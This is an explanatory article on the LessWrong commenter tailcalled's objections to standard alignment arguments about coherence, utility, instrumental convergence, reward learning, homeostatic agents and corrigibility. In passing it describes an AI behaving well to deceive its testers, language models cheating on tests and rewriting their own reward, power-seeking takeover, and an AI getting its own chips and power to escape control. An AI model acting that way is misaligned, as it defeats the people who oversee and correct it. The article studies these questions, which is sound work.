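# tailcalled's dissenting comments on standard AI alignment arguments

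## Who tailcalled is and which argument the comments dispute

tailcalled is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where people were arguing about the risks of advanced AI long before today's language models, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical research. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. tailcalled's views on it lie mostly in comments under other people's posts, and many of those comments dispute the reasoning behind alignment researchers' worry about powerful AI. tailcalled is not a general sceptic of that worry, though. On some points tailcalled agrees with the researchers, and on at least one tailcalled argues for a stronger claim than they usually make.

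Away from alignment, tailcalled writes about causality and psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement. Much of this work concerns latent variables, which are quantities that people can't observe directly but infer from things they can. In *Latent variable models, network models, and linear diffusion of sparse lognormals*, tailcalled points out that one ray of light reveals almost nothing about the object it bounced off, while many rays together let the eye work out what is there. tailcalled's *Latent variables for prediction markets* proposes letting people bet on such hidden quantities, roughly as an index fund lets an investor bet on many companies at once. tailcalled also posted the question *Will Manifold Markets have built-in support for reflective latent variables by 2025?* on a betting site and committed to judging the answer. tailcalled's Substack blog, which ran from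 August 2023 to April 2025, covers causal inference, autism research and quantum mechanics, but not alignment.

tailcalled was writing about alignment by November 11, 2022, the date of a short LessWrong post on why different goals lead to similar behavior. The comments go on into 2025 at least, since one of them extrapolates a trend in AI abilities that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, first published in March of that year. Whether tailcalled has kept commenting on alignment in 2026 is unclear.

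### The argument in five steps

Put as a list, the argument that the comments dispute runs like this:

1. Capable AI systems will be coherent, meaning that their choices will not work against one another.
2. A coherent system acts as an expected-utility maximizer.
3. Almost any utility function makes power useful.
4. Training does not reliably install the goal that the developers want.
5. So a capable system may take over.

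Few people would accept all five lines exactly as written, and some who fear an AI takeover don't rely on the first two. But the opening steps were not a straw man. EJT, a critic of the coherence argument, wrote in a LessWrong comment that the version being criticized had long been prominent on the site.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped much of LessWrong's thinking about AI, set out the coherence argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It begins with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. The diner then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. The diner now has the original slice and one penny less.

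The diner's rule for answering offers is a policy, which is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, such as taking an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above a third. The diner's policy is a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Keeping the slice and the penny would have been such an alternative. A coherence theorem is said to show that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximizer or follow a dominated strategy, though *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that any such theorem exists.

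People are often incoherent, so one might doubt that a capable AI would be coherent. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but replies that a powerful machine may waste resources only in ways too subtle for people to notice, in which case it makes sense for them to think of it as coherent. This claim is about how the machine looks from outside and leaves open what goes on inside.

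**Expected utility.** Suppose Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and ends with five apples and one orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges fits these trades, and Yudkowsky's point is that this inconsistency is linked to her loss. If an agent's trades fit fixed rates, an observer can express those rates as scores, such as 1 for an apple, 2 for an orange and 0.5 for a plum. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome such a score.

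Chance comes in when outcomes are uncertain. Say someone offers Alice a coin flip in return for one apple, with one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The score of an action is then the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

The coin flip scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 and keeping the apple scores 1, so Alice should take the bet. An expected-utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score, and the scores it gives to outcomes stay fixed.

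Yudkowsky is careful about how much this proves. Suppose a hospital administrator has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Leaving aside options too large for the budget, the administrator's choices must fit some single price per life, because otherwise moving the same money around would save more people. Yet the administrator may never have thought of a price. If every option costs either less than $500,000 per life or more than $600,000, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit the choices equally well. So the theorem, if it holds, lets us describe an agent's behavior as if it scored outcomes, but doesn't establish that the agent actually uses such scores to choose. Much of the later dispute is about that difference.

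**Agency and consequentialism.** tailcalled uses two more terms, agency and consequentialism, to locate the problem with these opening steps. In these threads, intelligence is the ability to predict and to search, and agency is the ability to steer the world toward some result. A weather service that forecasts a flood a week ahead shows intelligence, while the town engineer who closes the floodgates in time shows agency. In the LessWrong thread *is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents*, tailcalled described consequentialism as a way of converting intelligence into agency, in which the agent predicts what each available action would lead to and searches for the one that does best. A driver who compares the expected arrival times of three routes and takes the quickest is a consequentialist in this sense, while one who turns left at the church out of habit is not, even if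 both get home at the same time. The word does not refer here to the moral theory of the same name.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, a student saving for a motorbike and a couple saving for a wedding both want a raise. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *instrumental convergence thesis* lists self-preservation, preserving the agent's goals and acquiring resources as the usual candidates, and refers readers to a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

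The claim matters because it lets people predict some of what a system will do even when nobody can follow its plans. Predicting each move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would take a player as good as Deep Blue, but a much weaker player can predict that it will win. *Instrumental convergence*, an explanatory article on the idea, applies the same reasoning to the steps a system takes toward its goal. An observer who can't tell whether a superintelligent machine's goal is to make paperclips or diamonds can still guess, with some confidence, that it will try to get more resources.

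The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a more cautious version of the claim in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith argues that agents that are intelligent and strategic enough, and that plan in suitable ways, will by default have reason to gain and keep power because power helps with their objectives. An agent with a use for power would work against the people trying to correct it, whereas a polluted river is hard to clean but does not resist cleaning.

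**Training.** In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI with general abilities at or above human level, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't train good behavior in the situations where it matters most. Correcting a system means letting it make mistakes and marking them as mistakes, but a dangerous enough system's first mistake may leave no chance to correct it. The developers must therefore train under safe conditions and hope that the good behavior carries over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky doubts that it will, because greater intelligence gives a system options it lacked when it was weaker, and some problems appear only then. For instance, a system might behave well to deceive the people testing it.

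Developers often train a system by giving it a numerical reward when it does well. This training can go wrong by producing a reward optimizer, which is a system that would rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. It is like a student who would rather get the top grade without learning any French than learn French and fail the exam. Whether training on reward tends to produce reward optimizers is a separate question from whether it produces good systems.

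Carlsmith's report makes a separate argument for the last step, AI takeover, using six premises about what will happen by 2070. First, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans in areas such as science, strategy or persuasion. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power on a scale that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. Fifth, some of this power-seeking will grow until humanity permanently loses control. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith multiplied rough personal probabilities for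 the six premises and got about 5 percent in April 2021, then raised the estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

Three further terms come up when people discuss how to avoid this ending, or how soon it might come:

- Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let designated people correct it or shut it down. A builder who stops work when the client says stop, while thinking the client mistaken, is being corrigible.
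- A homeostatic agent keeps certain quantities within a range and pushes none of them without limit. People treat food this way when they eat until they're full and then leave the table.
- The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes half the time. If a job takes an experienced bookkeeper an hour, and the system gets jobs of that length right on every other attempt, its time horizon for bookkeeping is one hour.

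### Which steps tailcalled attacks

tailcalled rejects the use that alignment researchers make of coherence and utility. An agent can be approximately coherent and have next to no agency, tailcalled argues, and on that ground one comment calls the basic assumption of the field wrong. A narrower objection concerns the mathematics: tailcalled holds that the methods for working out a utility function from a policy assume an agent free of systematic errors.

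Most defenders of the argument treat the pull toward power as a hazard that accompanies general intelligence. tailcalled (2022) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, tracing both to the same source and adding that people want AI systems to have it. The difficulty, on this view, is how to direct an AI's pursuit of power, which puts tailcalled close to Yudkowsky on the unreliability of training. Several comments criticize proposed remedies more than the original worry. tailcalled doubts that a homeostatic agent would withstand an opponent who set out to manipulate it, and sees a conflict between an AI's readiness to follow instructions and its ability to resist malicious ones.

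tailcalled's remarks on takeover are less settled. In one thread tailcalled asks whether people might give up control voluntarily, thinking the arrangement temporary, and find that they can't get it back. That would be a permanent loss of control without any AI having to seize it.

Carlsmith's case for worry could still hold if tailcalled is right about coherence. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility maximization and assumes only systems that make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, so someone could reject every coherence theorem and still accept all six of Carlsmith's premises. But such planning is very nearly what these threads call consequentialism, so tailcalled's doubts about consequentialism do bear on Carlsmith's argument. Those doubts are harder to interpret than the doubts about the theorems. The 2022 post gives reasons to expect consequentialism to be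 pervasive, and in the thread on virtue tailcalled reports having tried hard to find another route from intelligence to agency and found nothing convincing. Both remarks are somewhat hard to reconcile with the comment that the field's basic assumption is wrong.

### Comments as evidence

Some of that difficulty comes from the comments' form. The 2022 post lays out its reasoning under headings, and tailcalled thanked a proofreader at the end. The comments are mostly a few sentences or paragraphs long. tailcalled wrote each one in reply to a particular remark by one person, and often left out what they both took for granted. A sweeping line in a comment may be a considered view or just what seemed worth saying in that exchange.

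tailcalled's answers sometimes depended on how the question was framed. In one exchange, tailcalled worked out a date by which AI might solve a very large research problem. When pressed, tailcalled explained that tailcalled didn't really believe the question's premises and had assumed the other person wanted some sort of answer anyway. Quoting the date alone would misrepresent it as a forecast tailcalled endorsed.

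Quotations can also be mistaken for tailcalled's own views, because people on LessWrong often begin a reply by copying the sentence they are answering. One of tailcalled's replies in the thread on virtue opens with the other person's claim that virtue is already known and needs only to be pursued, which tailcalled then attacks.

Many of the exchanges end unresolved. In that same thread, tailcalled and the other commenter argued for about a dozen replies over whether an agent guided by virtues must have a utility function. Partway through, the other commenter conceded a point, but tailcalled replied that this had not been the argument and kept asking for an explicit procedure that would turn intelligence into virtuous action. The other commenter had not supplied one when the exchange ended with a complaint about strawmanning and a refusal to continue.

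## Coherence, utility functions and agency

In April 2025, LessWrong user mattmacdermott asked whether an AI driven by virtues would also tend to seek power. Such an AI would try to embody some trait, admirable or not, and would plan for outcomes only when embodying the trait required it. For example, an AI that tries to be a good friend might have to organize a birthday party, and would work out the best way to do it as a consequentialist would. mattmacdermott asked whether there was any reason to think that taking over the world would be the best way to embody such a trait.

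tailcalled answered that no virtue-based method is known to convert intelligence into agency as consequentialism does. A virtue, tailcalled suggested, is the behavior that some motive produces and isn't itself a motive. Building a loyal friend would then be ordinary programming. Someone writes code for the case where the friend is ill, more code for the case where the friend asks for a loan, and so on. This avoids instrumental convergence, because the programmer specifies each behavior separately and can make any exception. But the work grows with every situation the program has to handle. A chess program that searches ahead is different. Its table of piece values doesn't clearly determine any single move, yet it affects nearly all of them.

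David Manheim, another commenter, thought this misread virtue ethics. Aristotle's virtues include practical wisdom, which involves understanding what will follow from an action, and even a rule like "be a loyal friend" takes intelligence to apply. In Manheim's view, a virtuous agent uses its intelligence to choose in keeping with its virtues. tailcalled replied that nobody had denied that virtuous agents predict consequences, and that a procedure can include a prediction step and still be a procedure. tailcalled's objection was that Manheim's account lacked a rule for turning those predictions into choices, such as consequentialism's rule of taking the option with the highest score.

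### Does every decision-maker have a utility function?

Manheim answered that virtue ethics does imply a utility function, because anything that outputs decisions implies one, and that a more intelligent agent would score higher on that function. The rest of the exchange was mostly about these two claims.

mattmacdermott objected that the first is true only in a boring sense. The objection used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and each new state depends only on the last one and the agent's action. In such a model, mattmacdermott pointed out, some policies don't maximize any utility function over states, apart from one that gives every state the same score. Picture a guard who can stay in a room or walk to the one next door, and who always walks. If the first room scores higher, the guard would do better to stay there. If the second does, the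 guard should stay in that one. Only equal scores make endless walking optimal, and equal scores make everything else optimal too.

The claim holds if we score whole histories, giving 1 to exactly what the guard does and 0 to anything else. This works for any behavior, which is why it is boring. Manheim replied that the boring sense was enough to show that utility rises with intelligence, but it isn't, because the guard already scores 1 and a cleverer guard who did anything different would score 0.

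tailcalled sided with mattmacdermott and added an example. Suppose the state of the world has three parts, x, y and z. Most of the agent's actions affect all three in complicated ways, but a few simply set y to a chosen value. Now take a policy that does nothing except copy some function of x into y. If x is an event and y is a log or a broadcast, this is a virtue of sharing information.

Say x is the number of people waiting at a clinic, y is the number on a board by the door, and z is everything else. The agent can update the board every ten minutes, and one person arrives each minute. The obvious way to turn the copying policy into a goal is to have the agent minimize the mismatch:

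$$|f(x)-y|$$

Here f(x) = x. An agent that copies x onto the board does nothing to the door, and the board is ten people short before each update. An agent that minimizes the mismatch between the board and x can do better by locking the door, because x then stops changing and the board stays correct all day.

tailcalled didn't say that no utility function could capture this virtue, only that it is quite difficult in general. A designer might penalize the agent for interfering with x, but would then have to define what x would have been if the agent had left it alone. So a rule that takes one line to write as a procedure can be hard to write as a score for outcomes. That is useful to anyone who hopes for virtue-driven AI. It doesn't answer tailcalled's own challenge, though, because copying a number takes hardly any intelligence.

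### The ice-cream example

tailcalled raised the objection about systematic errors against Manheim's second claim. An agent whose intelligence varies will make more of these errors at some levels of intelligence than at others, and the methods for inferring a utility function don't allow for that. Manheim didn't see why the methods had to rule out such errors, so tailcalled sketched one of the methods.

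Offer an agent one option after another, always following the one it prefers, until you reach the best scenario of all. Then follow the ones it rejects down to the worst. Give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Any other option can now go up against a lottery that yields the best scenario with probability p and the worst otherwise. The expected utility of the lottery is

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p$$

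The agent takes the lottery when p is near 1 and the option when p is near 0. The option's utility is the value of p at which the agent switches.

Suppose, as tailcalled did, that true virtue consists of seeking and eating ice cream. An agent can either help at a street fair, where helpers get ice cream at the end, or take three dollars, which is too little to buy ice cream. (The fair and the numbers here are only for illustration.) The agent isn't intelligent enough to work out that helping leads to ice cream. When an observer runs the lottery test, it switches at 0.3 for the fair and 0.5 for the money, and it takes the money. A more intelligent version of the agent works out the connection and helps at the fair. It does better by the standard of true virtue, but it scores 0.3 instead of 0.5 on the utility function the observer derived from the first agent.

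The problem extends beyond ice cream because the method is designed to find a function that the agent's existing choices maximize. If the options stay the same, a smarter agent that chooses differently can't score higher on that function and will usually score lower. Intelligence could still raise the score by opening up new options, such as a better-paid job for an agent that seems to care about money, but it would then be increasing the wrong quantity.

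One objection, which is partly right, is that the first agent valued ice cream all along and was merely misinformed. Savage's theorem, which *There are no coherence theorems* also discusses, derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. An observer using it might conclude that the agent loves ice cream and thought the fair unlikely to have any. This accounts for errors caused by missing facts, but not for those of an agent that has all the facts and fails to put them together. Such failures are a large part of what makes one agent less intelligent than another. tailcalled's phrase "no systematic errors" is therefore a little too broad, but the argument still holds for the errors that matter here.

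Manheim conceded part of the point before tailcalled had explained the ice-cream case. Manheim granted that a stupid and biased agent might not realize that intelligence would make it more virtuous, so it had been wrong to say that intelligence always raises the score. But Manheim maintained that any agent that wasn't idiotic would still value intelligence. tailcalled replied that the argument was instead about whether anyone can recover what virtue requires from the behavior of an agent that sometimes gets virtue wrong.

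Manheim then said that virtue ethics takes virtue as known. If virtue is ice cream, intelligence helps an agent get more of it without eating so much that it falls ill. This is probably Manheim's best position, and tailcalled didn't disagree with it. But it abandons the way Manheim had arrived at a utility function, because the score now comes from a prior idea of virtue instead of the agent's decisions. Manheim also accused tailcalled of reducing virtue to a fixed goal, when a virtuous agent would keep reconsidering what virtue requires. tailcalled replied that the utility function had been Manheim's idea, and that the ice cream stood in for the explicit method Manheim had never provided. The exchange ended when tailcalled refused to continue until Manheim stopped "strawmanning me".

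tailcalled had the better of the argument about utility functions. The challenge to name a virtue-based route from intelligence to agency is harder to judge, because one commenter's failure to produce a method is weak evidence that there isn't one. mattmacdermott's design suggests a compromise in which virtues direct a consequentialist planner. Another commenter in the thread objected that this hides most of the difficulty: if people knew how to make a planner serve a virtue, they could probably use the same technique to make it serve them.

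Other writers on LessWrong also treat the source of an AI's abilities as the central question. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* points out that an AI choosing at random would almost never found a company and run it for years, so an AI that managed this must have some way of finding the right actions. It argues that only two explanations work in practice, one of which is consequentialism. *Foom & Doom 2* uses the title question of a 2023 post by tailcalled, "Where do you get your capabilities from?", to explain how today's language models can be mostly nice while later systems scheme by default.

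### "It's all fake"

tailcalled went much further that spring in the comment that rejects the field's basic assumption. The assumption in question is that consequentialism is an extremely powerful but hard-to-align source of agency. tailcalled called this "basically wrong", dismissed the coherence theorems as a justification for it, since even an approximately consequentialist system can be completely un-agentic, and concluded that the field is "all fake". Someone had apparently taken this for the view of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, and tailcalled answered that it was tailcalled's own.

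The observation about coherence is easy to accept, since a shopkeeper who turns down every offer will never lose money through inconsistent trades but will never sell anything either. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had earlier made a similar point using the example of a creature that lies twitching on the ground. It maximizes expected utility if we score its whole history as we did the guard's. So we can't tell whether a creature pursues goals in any worrying way just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility.

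Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) is probably the best answer to Shah, and it also applies to tailcalled. Grace argues that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while people worried about AI want to know what is likely. She adds that a creature's coherence depends on what it actually prefers, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior.

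Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it instead prefers more money and a better membership, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and more coherent programs may outcompete it.

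Grace expects such changes to make a system more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will then pursue much the same things as before with less waste, and is unlikely to end up twitching on the ground. A company would likewise waste less if it stopped rotating among three chief executives with different plans.

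But this argument is about the direction of change, while tailcalled's comment is about how much agency there is to begin with. If the shopkeeper's preferences are already consistent, nothing pushes the shopkeeper to change. If a system has almost no ability to affect the world, removing its internal conflicts will leave it with almost none. Grace also says that the strength of the pressure is unknown, that it may not apply to a system without anything like preferences, and that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. These points are all compatible with tailcalled's coherent but un-agentic system. Grace does show that we can infer little from the existence of such systems about which ones developers will build, because developers who want an assistant that gets things done will keep changing one that doesn't.

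### Agents with gaps in their preferences

tailcalled's comment treats the coherence theorems as real but too weak. EJT, whom LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists as Elliott Thornley, denies that they exist. The theorem that people cite most often, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that an agent's choices fit some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't mention dominated strategies at all. The other theorems that *There are no coherence theorems* examines either don't mention them, concern only an agent's beliefs, or assume some of the axioms from the start.

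Linking the axioms to dominated strategies requires an argument that breaking an axiom leaves the agent worse off. EJT focuses on the completeness axiom, which says that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option is enough to end indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, for example, will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. EJT calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps can't be an expected-utility maximizer.

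An agent with this gap in its preferences might be exploited. Suppose it has the egg and the dollar. It may trade them for the album, since it doesn't prefer either, and then trade the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. EJT's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, the agent won't accept the egg without it, so it keeps the album. This doesn't violate its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. EJT shows that the policy always works this way if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

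One critic in the comments said the title was wrong, since these are theorems and they do concern coherence. The critic also asked for a realistic example of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested a system that recognizes when a situation is unlike its training and then does nothing. The dispute over the title is mostly about words. EJT is right that none of the cited results is a coherence theorem in the sense the argument for worry depends on.

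Gaps in an agent's preferences also make the lottery test harder to apply. An agent might choose the album over any lottery with p below 0.3, choose the lottery when p is above 0.6, and have no preference in between. It then has no single switching point to define a utility. tailcalled had allowed for something like this by limiting the method to "reasonable" policies and admitting that the definition of reasonable is controversial.

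But EJT's argument doesn't support the claim that the field is fake. An agent with a gap between eggs and albums could be very good at getting both, so it would have agency without a utility function. The comment by tailcalled describes the opposite case, coherence without agency. Together, they mean that neither coherence nor its absence is a good guide to how dangerous a system is. Neither argument shows that consequentialism is weak, which tailcalled would need to show to call the fear itself wrong.

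### Energy and the model of an agent

The 2024 post *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* may explain some of tailcalled's doubts about that power. According to tailcalled, people on LessWrong usually picture an agent as something that takes in information across a boundary, updates a model of the world, and outputs whichever action scores best. tailcalled objects that this picture leaves out energy. People eat and push things with their muscles, so they exchange energy with the world as well as information.

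According to tailcalled, ignoring energy leads to bad models of the world. In a video of cubes sliding and tumbling, a few numbers describe the motion, but the scratches on the cubes and the changing light may take far more information to record. A model that tries to capture as much information as possible will therefore spend much of its effort on scratches, even though the material missing from a scratch weighs almost nothing compared with the cube. tailcalled proposes that a model should track what carries the most energy, but admits that a neural network can't detect energy in a picture and that no one has shown how to train it to.

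The best objection in the comments is that most energy is useless. The oceans contain an enormous amount of energy, but nearly all of it is in a form that nobody can exploit. The commenter argued that free energy, the part that can do work, is what matters, and that agents learn to spot it quickly because its sources are so informative. tailcalled agreed that free energy is especially important but doubted that people on LessWrong give it much thought. tailcalled wrote that it is cheap and that anyone with a power outlet and a snack cabinet is hardly constrained by it.

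That reply weakens the post, because if energy rarely limits what people can do, it is less clear why a model of their behavior should be built around it. Small things can also matter a great deal. A signature, for example, takes very little ink but may transfer a house. tailcalled leaves open whether the idea should cover looser kinds of energy, such as vitality. These might account for the signature, but the post doesn't say how to measure them.

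## Reward, bounded goals and obedience

Even if we can infer little about what an AI will want from coherence, we might infer more from how developers train it. They train many systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. A natural guess is that such a system ends up wanting reward, which would give it a reason to seize control of whatever produces the reward.

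The alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes this guess in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, and most of that processing is about trash, such as grabbing a wrapper when one is in view. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Turner asks why it would then press the button itself. Its decisions come from habits about trash, and if it cares about clean floors, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up.

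Turner's case rests partly on the mathematics of policy-gradient training, a family of methods that raise or lower the probability of each action directly. The basic version changes a network's parameters, θ, in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\right]$$

Here τ is one run through the task, R(τ) is the total reward for that run, and π is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at each step. The gradient of the logarithm is the change in the parameters that makes that action more likely, and the reward multiplies it. For the same run, a reward of 2 therefore produces twice the update that a reward of 1 would, and a reward of 0 produces none. Reward controls how much the network learns from each run, but the network may never represent reward.

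Turner argues that training selects for anything that always comes with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward. For example, if a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors seeking red objects just as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

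In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient training, in which the learning method has no model of the world to plan with. Turner had already accepted that some designs maximize reward, such as AIXI, an idealized agent that is defined as a reward maximizer and that no computer could run.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so training should tend to favor that strategy. This is most plausible when reward and task often differ, for example when the people scoring an AI's answers rate some wrong ones highly. Another critic pointed out that model-free training can produce a system that tracks reward. A network without memory that has learned to choose the left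 of two levers will keep choosing it after the reward moves to the right. A network that sees its past rewards can learn to switch after about five failures, with no further training. This is a good reason not to rely on the term "model-free". But the only task in the lever game is getting the reward, so the game can't show that a system would prefer reward to the task.

Much of the later argument was about which algorithms people had in mind. Nick Bostrom had written that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize reward, which Turner called "nonsense" in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). A commenter on the post objected that Bostrom had described a different kind of algorithm, one that learns to estimate how useful each situation is for getting future reward. The objection seems right as a reading of Bostrom, but it leaves open which kind of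 algorithm better describes future AI.

Language models have since become known for cheating on tests, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Asked whether this refuted the essay, Turner replied that finding an unintended way to score well is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. When Anthropic, an AI company, gradually nudged a model toward rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner conceded that reward-seeking is more likely than the essay had suggested, because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins.

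tailcalled's position on Turner's thesis is unclear. But tailcalled's doubts about bounded goals don't depend on the thesis, because they concern how an agent fares against opponents, regardless of how it got its goals.

### Homeostatic agents

If developers could choose what an AI wants, they might make it homeostatic, so that it can have enough of something. A LessWrong user who had read the site for fifteen years still didn't see why so many people there thought advanced agents would inevitably be unbounded consequentialists, which never have enough of the outcome they pursue. The user argued that homeostatic agents should have a considerable advantage as long as cooperation is beneficial.

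tailcalled objected that homeostatic agents are easy to exploit. An opponent can tamper with the quantity that the agent maintains, or with the signals it uses to measure that quantity, in some way the designers didn't foresee. Imagine a greenhouse controller that opens the vents whenever the temperature passes 25 degrees. A rival who wants to kill the crop in January only has to hold a hand warmer against the thermometer.

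This hardly matters when the owner has full control over the agent and its surroundings. tailcalled was thinking of agents that keep law and order or fight wars, where opponents search for such weaknesses. As attacks improve, defenders have to work harder to avoid losing, and an agent with a known list of responses becomes a poor choice. The defenders would have to replace it with something less bounded or accept defeat.

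tailcalled therefore thought that people were worrying about the wrong machines. Instead of asking why a coding assistant or a tutor would turn evil, they should ask the same about a bot that protects someone's friends from spies and automated propaganda. Another commenter wanted to know what "turn evil" meant here, and why anyone would give such a bot goals of its own.

In reply, tailcalled described a think tank that sends out bots to befriend your friends and win their votes. Your own bot checks the claims they spread, works out how the think tank is organized and warns your friends. But it's hard to specify how far your bot should go. If it goes too far, you may end up as paranoid about outsiders as a cult member. A military agency's version might get rid of every adversary and leave a totalitarian society. tailcalled added that the difficulty of aligning such a bot could stop people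 from building it, which would leave them at the mercy of whoever was manipulating them.

The other commenter agreed that a homeostatic agent is doomed once one of its feedback mechanisms starts pushing the wrong way. But they said a maximizer that relies on a model of the world has the same problem, since another agent can exploit any gap between the model and the world. tailcalled replied that the argument was about bounded versus unbounded agents, not models, and that even a huge collection of rules of thumb could behave like an unbounded consequentialist. When the objection came up again, tailcalled answered that a maximizer that fails to account for a manipulation is bounded in that respect and so isn't truly unbounded.

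That answer is true only by definition. An agent that overlooks nothing can't be fooled, but nobody can build one. The reply to tailcalled pointed out that "unbounded" can mean either wanting as much as possible of something or reasoning without limits. For example, an agent that wants unlimited money can still be fooled by a forged check.

tailcalled then put the argument differently. What defines a homeostatic agent, on this version, is that particular situations set off particular behaviors that satisfy its drives. This is why people expect to be able to out-think it, but anyone who can do that can also list its weaknesses. The other commenter conceded having misread the definition, and the exchange ended.

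This version is better, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If a warehouse guard acts only when the alarm sounds, thieves who cut the alarm wire will beat it every night. They may also fool a guard that wants as few thefts as possible, but that guard has a reason to count the stock and find out how they got in. So an open-ended goal gives an agent a reason to look for its own blind spots, which is an advantage in a long conflict but doesn't make the agent impossible to exploit. It also gives the agent a reason to take intrusive measures, such as searching the warehouse's customers.

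A bounded goal doesn't necessarily limit an agent to a few behaviors, either. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and nothing else. The worry is that a mild agent like this may turn itself into a much stronger optimizer, or build one. It might put sensors and walls around the bin to keep the number from changing. Such an agent would be hard to exploit even though its goal is bounded. tailcalled's argument therefore counts against agents that only react, not against every agent with a bounded goal. This does little to help the case for homeostatic AI, because an agent that plans so far ahead is no longer easy to predict.

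The other commenter had also argued that homeostatic agents make good allies and trading partners, and that this would help them compete. tailcalled thought people would rather run them like language models, which tailcalled described as homeostatic agents whose unsatisfied drives come from prompts. An owner doesn't need to trade with a system like that. This may explain why few people would want independent homeostatic agents, but it doesn't show that an alliance of them would lose to a maximizer that nobody trusts.

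### Corrigibility

Someone who needs a capable guard but fears its goals might try to make it corrigible. tailcalled doubts that human examples give much reason to expect this to work. In one exchange, tailcalled asked for an example of a person who chooses to be corrigible to someone with much less expertise, without depending on them for resources or information. Most everyday deference doesn't meet these conditions. For example, an engineer who defers to a manager needs the salary, and an apprentice who defers to a master knows less than the master.

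One suggestion was a person who could easily become a dictator but follows the will of the majority, even when they disagree with it. tailcalled asked whether this person resigns over the disagreement or stays and makes policy they know will be bad. Only the person who stays is much like a corrigible AI, since the one who resigns is refusing to do the job. Another suggestion was a good parent who listens to a child's dreams, and tailcalled asked for more detail. tailcalled doesn't seem to have commented further in the exchange.

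Medicine offers a better example. A hospital doctor may think that a patient is making a terrible mistake by refusing a blood transfusion, and still not give it. The doctor knows far more about transfusions and doesn't rely on that patient for a salary. Courts and medical boards enforce the patient's right to refuse, so the doctor isn't entirely free to choose. But tailcalled asked only about dependence on the person who gets to decide, and many doctors would respect a refusal without any threat of punishment. The example shows that expertise and deference can go together, but not that developers can train an AI to combine them.

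tailcalled was more willing to accept the case of a soldier who obeys a commander. A soldier can do little without supplies and intelligence, which come through a commander who is at least as capable. tailcalled granted that it might be fairly feasible to make an AI corrigible in the same position. But the commander would probably be another AI, and obedience to it would then not be enough. People would still need the AI at the top to obey them, and that one would have no more capable commander to depend on. They could keep it dependent for a while by controlling its electricity and computer chips, but this would give it a reason to get its own.

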